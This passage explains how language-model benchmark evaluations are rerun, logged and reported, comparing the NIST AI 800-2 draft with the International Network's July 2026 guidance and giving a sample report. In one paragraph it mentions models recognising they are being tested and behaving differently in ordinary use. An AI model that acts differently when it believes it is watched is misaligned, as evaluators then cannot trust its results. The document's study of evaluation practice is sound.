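Researchers can test a claim by rerunning the evaluation instead of relying on the original report. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated small models whose developers had reported better mathematical reasoning after extra training. The original tests had used different harnesses, temperatures and output limits, and from one to 64 trials per question. Hochlehnert and colleagues used one harness, one container and one type of rented machine, and tuned the sampling settings for each model. They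 ran the three smallest benchmarks ten times and three others three times.

They tested nine models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct answers) from the same starting point, DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B. Two of the nine were meant to give shorter answers, not better ones. Of the other seven, only DeepScaleR had gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues considered robust across benchmarks. Some of the results on two 30-question mathematics competitions were:

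| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% ± 5.5 | 24.0% ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but the rerun showed no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no significant improvement in STILL-3, and FastCuRL's gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to the 2025 questions.

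The verdicts on STILL-3 and FastCuRL look too strict. The ± figures are standard deviations between single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points for STILL-3's 6.0-point lead on AIME 2024, and about 0.7 to 8.7 for FastCuRL's 4.7-point lead on AIME 2025. Both models probably improved on those questions, although a reader who makes many such comparisons will find a few false positives. But thirty questions are far too few to show an improvement of that size on new ones.

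Other claimed gains held up better. Reinforcement learning clearly improved models that had not been trained to follow instructions. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Oat-Zero raised the 7B version of Qwen2.5 Math from 64.3% to 79.4%, though Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Gains from training on worked solutions from stronger models also held up well. OpenThinker, for example, raised a general Qwen model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024. All these models are small and date from early 2025 or before, so the results are evidence about evaluation practice, not about the best current training methods.

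Rerunning an evaluation can introduce new errors. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same configuration on five computer clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several runs. A failed replication may therefore be partly due to the new set-up. The researchers released their code, prompts and outputs, so others can look for such effects.

Item-level logs make it much easier to find out why a rerun differs. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each answer with HELM's published records. In three cases, the differences would have looked like noise from the overall scores alone. On one benchmark, no answers could be compared because the order of the data had changed and the same recipe selected different items. On another, HELM's stored answers from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new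 ones contained text and scored slightly higher. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the marks agreed, which is consistent with random sampling.

### How much to publish

Publishing full logs would allow all these checks, but a log contains the questions and often a correct solution. Developers may accidentally train future models on it, and an agent with internet access may find it during a test. Bean and colleagues recommend holding some items back and adding a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers recognise benchmark text and remove it from training data, provided they look for it.

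An evaluator can also publish the score for every item and trial, identifying items by code number and withholding the text. Readers could then compute paired comparisons and clustered standard errors, but they could not detect a faulty scorer and would have to trust the evaluator on that.

Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Logs can contain personal data, a company's scaffold and system messages, or working instructions for a cyberattack. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest, and they want developers to release logs on these terms by default. This is a reasonable compromise, but its value depends on who chooses the evaluators and who decides what to remove, because a company that controls both could hide embarrassing transcripts as well as trade secrets.

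Storage is a weaker reason to keep logs private, at least for text. At about four characters per token, the 25.6 billion tokens in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment take up roughly 100 gigabytes before compression, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Screenshots and full container copies take far more space, so evaluators may have to keep those for only a sample of trials. Rerunning evaluations costs much more than storing their logs. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agents, repeated runs or human marking.

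If a benchmark's questions are already public, evaluators have little reason to withhold anything from the logs except private data. For a secret test, the evaluator could publish the score for each question, give the full logs to independent reviewers, and release them publicly once the questions are no longer in use. Publishing a hash of the full log with the original score would let readers confirm later that nobody had altered the log.

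## Published standards for running and reporting evaluations

Evaluators who publish the details behind a score have to decide which ones to include. If one report gives only the temperature and another gives only the container's memory limit, readers can't tell whether the two scores are comparable. Public bodies and researchers have begun to issue shared lists of what evaluators should do and disclose, mostly as voluntary advice.

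### Who issued the standards and whom they bind

CAISI, the US centre whose cheating audits are described above, released the first public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on January 30, 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They are meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. NIST took comments until March 31 and asked, among other things, which practices were established and which were still emerging.

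By early December 2026, NIST had apparently not published a final version of AI 800-2. Meanwhile, it has changed its document numbering and renamed CAISI, which is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Recent drafts use "SI" where earlier ones used "AI". In August, NIST was still collecting comments on a document numbered AI 200-2. In November, it released a draft on attacks against machine learning as SP 2400-102, and later that month NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on SP 2400-801. That document concerns uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI, and is not the final text of AI 800-2 despite the similar number. The final benchmark guidance may get a new number too, so anyone who cites AI 800-2 should give the date and call it a draft. Its companion, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistical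 methods described earlier.

The second document is *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, completed in July 2026. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, dates from November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the document, which is not binding, the Network's first guidance of this kind. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators (organisations that test other people's models) and assumes they will use existing benchmarks. It refers readers to the NIST draft for details on many points, so it may need revising if NIST's final text differs.

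The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is sound within the test, and externally valid if it also holds under real-world conditions. These are goals, and developers still have to work out how many trials or which logs would meet them.

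In 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a voluntary standard for the reports that developers publish about new models. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

Voluntary guidance can become binding in practice if other organizations require it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer that accepted only evaluations run according to the NIST practices, for example, would make those practices compulsory for its customers.

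### The NIST draft and the Network's guidance compared

NIST divides its practices into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* discusses the draft practice by practice, and Smith (2026) summarises the draft's main recommendations in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The table lists these alongside the Network's advice.

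| Part of the evaluation | NIST draft, January 2026 | The Network, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mentions tests of how sensitive results are to the prompt | Adjust prompts only on items kept for that purpose, and record every change and its effect |
| Inference settings | Document them; more reasoning effort can raise both the score and the cost | Justify the temperature and similar settings; report reasoning effort, the provider, and whether safeguards were on |
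| Scaffold | Covers scaffolds, budgets and stopping conditions | Out of scope |
| Sandbox | Covers its configuration and treats internet access as a major decision | Mostly out of scope, but cut off internet access where it isn't essential |
| Scorer | Covers scoring settings and common bugs | Use the same criteria and graders for every model, and check LLM judges against human marks |
| Trials | Balance cost against uncertainty | Run several per item; document the number and how they are combined |
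| Uncertainty | Report standard errors or confidence intervals, which may leave out the effects of prompts and environments | Report standard errors or intervals |
| Logs | Consider reporting item-level results; releasing transcripts is an emerging practice | Keep full logs of the model and any judge, and label each run's purpose |
| Versioning | Track results and follow good software practice | Number each version of the evaluation and record the code's commit |

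The second document builds on the first, so the two overlap heavily. The largest difference in coverage is agents, which NIST includes and the Network leaves to others. The Network also leaves out how to interpret results, whereas NIST has a practice on making qualified claims, such as "Model A solved 70% of these 500 tasks in this scaffold" rather than "Model A can do 70% of a programmer's work."

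The Network mainly wants evaluators to keep their logs, while NIST also raises the possibility of releasing them, which would let outsiders check the scores.

The Network's position on comparability separates how models produce answers from how evaluators mark them. Marking should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. This is close to OpenAI's advice to match the set-up to the claim.

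The Network's list of inference settings includes whether the developer's safeguards were active, which many benchmark reports omit. A model might score 40% on a set of security puzzles because it refuses half of them, and a reader who doesn't know that could mistake the refusals for a lack of skill. The Network also wants evaluators to report any sign in the transcripts that a model recognised it was being tested, because it might behave differently in ordinary use, although the absence of such signs doesn't prove that the model was unaware.

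For version numbers, the Network suggests semantic versioning, a common scheme in software. In version 2.1.3 of an evaluation, the 2 would increase after a major redesign, the 1 after additions or adjustments, and the 3 after bug fixes. Even a bug fix can change scores substantially. The correction to Hugging Face's image-overlap calculation, for example, could lower a score by more than 20 points. Evaluators should therefore say whether each new version changes any scores.

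The Network advises evaluators to alternate between small debugging runs and larger checks until they trust the configuration, before they pay for a full run. It also recommends comparing early results with published scores to catch a provider that serves a damaged version of the model. For this comparison it suggests the exploratory set, which has about two to five items. On five items, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 20 points, so the check would reveal a model that returns nonsense, but detecting a 10-point drop would require a larger set.

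### Exploratory, tuning and final items

Evaluators run benchmark items to find out whether changes to prompts or settings help. The Network recommends dividing the benchmark into three sets with no items in common. The evaluator reads the model's answers to a handful of exploratory items to see how it behaves, and compares prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items. The reported score comes from the final set, typically 20% to 30% of the items, which the evaluator should not look at until tuning is finished. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

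Tuned items give inflated scores partly because the evaluator picks the winner. Take the 500 items on which model A scored 70%, and set aside 5 for exploration, 370 for tuning and 125 for the final score. Suppose the evaluator tries ten prompts that are in fact equally good, so that A's chance of success on each item is the same with all of them. Inconsistent answers accounted for 0.07 of A's variance, so chance gives each prompt's score on the tuning set a standard deviation of

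√(0.07/370) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 2.1 points here, above their common mean. An evaluator who reported the winning score would therefore publish about 72% for a model whose real accuracy is 70%. With 1,000 candidate prompts, which an automatic optimiser might well generate, the expected excess would be about 4.5 points. If the evaluator runs the winning prompt on the 125 final items, the expected score is 70% again, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over.

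Prompts can also overfit to particular items. An evaluator who reads A's failures might notice that several tasks require dates in the form day/month/year, and add that to the instructions. A will now pass those tasks, but the change doesn't help on tasks without dates, so A's score rises more on the tuning set than it would on new tasks. If the evaluator compares two models but tuned the prompt for only one, the extra gain looks like a real lead.

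The final set stays clean only if the evaluator uses it once. Someone who sees a disappointing final score, changes the prompt and runs the final items again has turned them into tuning items. Related items also need to stay in the same set. If half the questions about a passage are in the tuning set, a prompt adjusted to those questions may do unusually well on the other half in the final set.

The recommended percentages make scores on small benchmarks much less precise. With 125 final items, A's 95% interval widens from ±4.0 to ±8.0 points, and the interval on the gap between A and B widens from ±3.5 to ±7.1. A quarter of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would give an interval of about ±13 points at a score of 70%. Tuning also takes most of the computing, since testing ten prompts on 370 items requires 3,700 trials, compared with 125 for the final score.

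The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator choosing among a few prompts could reverse the proportions, tuning on 125 items and reporting on 370, which would narrow A's interval to ±4.7 points. However, tuning on very few items can pick a poor prompt, as Aali and colleagues' optimiser did on MMLU-Pro. If similar tasks exist outside the benchmark, it is often best to tune on those and keep every benchmark item for the final score.

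### A sample report

The following report describes one complete comparison. The benchmark, models and settings are invented, and the scores are those of models A and B from the section on statistics. The items are now programming tasks for an agent, so that the report can include details of the scaffold and sandbox.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare A and B in one shared scaffold. The result does not estimate the best that either can do |
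| Evaluator | Independent; neither developer paid for the test or saw the results beforehand |
| Benchmark | Version 2.1.0, all 500 tasks, each from a different software project. The tasks are public, so either model may have trained on them |
| Models | A, version of September 1, 2026; B, version of October 15, 2026; each through its developer's own service, November 3 to 5, 2026 |
| Prompt | Template 1.4, the same for both. Chosen from six candidates on 40 tasks outside the benchmark, using both models. Full text and hashes in the logs |
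| Inference settings | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, up to 32,000 tokens per response, standard safeguards on |
| Scaffold | Version 3.2, with a command line and a file editor. Limits of 100 steps and 2 million tokens; one submission |
| Sandbox | A fresh container for each trial, with images pinned by digest. Two processors, 4 GB of memory guaranteed and 12 GB at most, no network access |
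| Scorer | Version 1.2. All required tests must pass in a fresh container; no partial credit. The reference solutions pass all 500 tasks, and an agent that does nothing passes none |
| Failed trials | Reaching a limit counts as a failure (A 19, B 14), as does refusing (none). Provider errors: up to three retries, after which none remained |
| Trials | One per task; the score is pass@1 |
| Scores | A: 350 of 500, 70.0% (95% Wilson interval 65.8% to 73.9%). B: 365 of 500, 73.0% (68.9% to 76.7%) |
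| Difference | B leads by 3.0 points (95% paired interval −0.5 to +6.5). Both solved 317 tasks, neither solved 102, only A solved 33, only B solved 48 |
| Power | 38% for a true lead of 3 points; 80% for a lead of 5.1 points |
| Not in the intervals | Other prompts, other scaffolds, and any errors in the tests |
| Transcript checks | One person read 50 transcripts chosen at random and found no copied solutions |
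| Logs | Marks for every task are public. Independent reviewers can obtain the full logs, including the harness's commit |
| Conclusion | B may be better than A at tasks like these, but this run does not establish it |

With the full report, a reader can see that the test was too small to show whether B is better than A, and can recalculate the intervals from the counts. A reader given only "A 70%, B 73%" would probably conclude that B is better. The full report also has enough detail for another evaluator to attempt a rerun, though the companies that serve the models may have changed their software since.

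Most of these entries take almost no work to produce, because the harness can copy the settings from its log. The transcript checks, the tests of the scorer and the trials on the 40 extra tasks take more. Somebody also has to write the purpose and the conclusion, where a careless evaluator could still overstate the result.

Even with this report, it would take several trials per task to tell whether the 33 tasks that only A solved reflect a lasting strength or a lucky run.

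### How much evaluators already disclose

Evaluation reports usually give far less detail than this. The results that Batzner and colleagues collected seldom name the platform that ran the model, and few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed report uncertainty. Most of these evaluations predate the NIST draft, and all of them predate the Network's document, so the findings are a baseline for judging whether the standards change anything but can't show that the standards have failed.

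Software may do more than the documents themselves to get these standards adopted. Most of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined can't estimate the uncertainty of a score, so users have to calculate it separately. The Network recommends established frameworks such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot partly because they already handle logging and errors. At the Seoul meeting where the Network presented its guidance, AISI also showed an *Engineering Playbook* for evaluators.

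### Can small evaluators afford it?

Following every recommendation would be expensive. A small firm testing a chatbot for a hospital would have to tune prompts, run several trials per item, have people mark a sample for the judge, and read transcripts. The Network wrote the document for third-party evaluators and accepts that they often have limited resources. But it leaves a considerable gap by not saying which recommendations they should put first, or whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing counts as good practice.

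Disclosing the settings, calculating an interval and storing text logs take little effort or compute, but running extra trials takes far more. At the rate Bjarnason and colleagues measured, five runs of two models on SWE-bench Verified would use more than 2 billion tokens.

Standards could therefore reasonably require full disclosure from everyone and let the amount of testing depend on the decision at stake. A small evaluator who runs 100 items once and reports an interval of ±9 points has been honest about a weak test, and the hospital can decide whether it needs a stronger one. The Network similarly advises running a small trial, with spot checks by people, before committing to the full cost.

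### Reliability and agents

The Princeton researchers support the NIST draft but think it focuses too much on average accuracy. They point out that in NIST's own framework for managing AI risks, being "valid and reliable" is the foundation of trustworthy AI. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* proposes reliability as a separate objective with four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and safety. NIST treats the number of trials mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement.

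To test robustness, an evaluator would change the conditions on purpose, for example by rephrasing the instructions, reordering the fields in a database, or making some requests time out. In the Princeton experiments, agents often coped well with real technical faults but failed when someone reworded the same request. To test predictability, the evaluator asks the agent how confident it is and compares the answer with the outcome. Most agents could not tell the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, so it is risky to rely on them to ask for help.

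Faulty benchmarks distort these measures more than they distort accuracy. Suppose an agent is 95% confident and solves the task, but the answer key is wrong. The agent loses one mark and also looks badly overconfident. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known marking errors from τ-bench, predictability improved for almost every agent. Reliability results from an unaudited benchmark could therefore be misleading.

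Evaluators need transcripts to judge how serious an agent's failures are, because a pass rate doesn't distinguish an agent that formats a reply badly from one that refunds the wrong customer. On τ-bench, researchers had a language model check each trial against rules such as charging the correct amount, and incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation.

NIST can fairly reply that it wrote the draft about capability, acknowledged that many of the practices also apply to robustness, and listed worst-case measurement as an emerging practice. NIST also said in January that it expected to issue further guidelines for other types of evaluation, and the November draft on uplift is one of them. A single document on every property of an AI system would be long and slow to finish.

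Consistency seems the strongest candidate for inclusion, because once an evaluator has run several trials per item, pass^k can be calculated from the same marks. Robustness and confidence tests need new trials under new conditions, which adds to the expense. They seem more appropriate for agents that will act without supervision, for which the Princeton researchers note that even 90% accuracy may be too low.

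The Network's exclusion of agents is harder to defend on grounds of length, because differences in scaffolds and sandboxes have produced some of the largest differences in scores. Someone testing a coding agent could record every setting on the Network's list and still leave out the step limit and the container's memory. The Network warns that agents need further methods, and refers readers to the NIST draft, a protocol from METR, and work by Rabanser and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. For now, people evaluating agents should start with those sources.

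### Rules that age, and forms that nobody follows

Specific rules can go out of date within months. A standard that required SWE-Bench Pro when OpenAI recommended it would have been out of date before the end of the year. Many reasoning models don't let evaluators set the temperature, so a rule that fixed its value would be impossible to follow.

NIST expects to update its guidance as the science develops. Rules that require evaluators to disclose a setting last longer than rules that prescribe its value. For example, a rule that evaluators report the temperature, or say that the provider does not let them set it, works for both old and new models. The Network mostly takes this approach, except in its percentages for dividing a benchmark, which it marks as a starting point. A standard should also have its own version number, so that a report can state which edition the evaluator followed.

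A completed form may also be wrong. If an intermediary drops the reasoning-effort setting, as happened to Epoch AI, an honest evaluator could report "high" for a model that never received the instruction. Other evaluators may fill in every field truthfully but omit the nine configurations they tried before the one they published. The EU code gives a regulator some means of questioning a signatory about this, but nobody has that role for the voluntary standards.

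Preregistration would make such omissions easier to detect. The Network defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the planned experiments and a draft of the report before testing begins. It calls this best practice only in its glossary and does not include it among the steps evaluators should follow. If evaluators published a plan that listed one prompt and one scaffold, it would be harder for them to justify trying ten combinations and reporting only the best result.

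Outsiders can also rerun a random sample of the tasks. Some marks will change even if the configuration is the same. With an inconsistency of 0.07, two trials of model A on the same item give different marks 2 × 0.07 = 14% of the time, so a reviewer who repeats 50 of the 500 tasks should expect about 7 changed marks. Twenty changed marks would be strong evidence that something in the configuration differs from what was reported. The check needs only a tenth as many trials as the original run for that model. It would miss a difference that moves the score by only 2 or 3 points, but it would catch a wrong model version or a missing tool that changed many marks.
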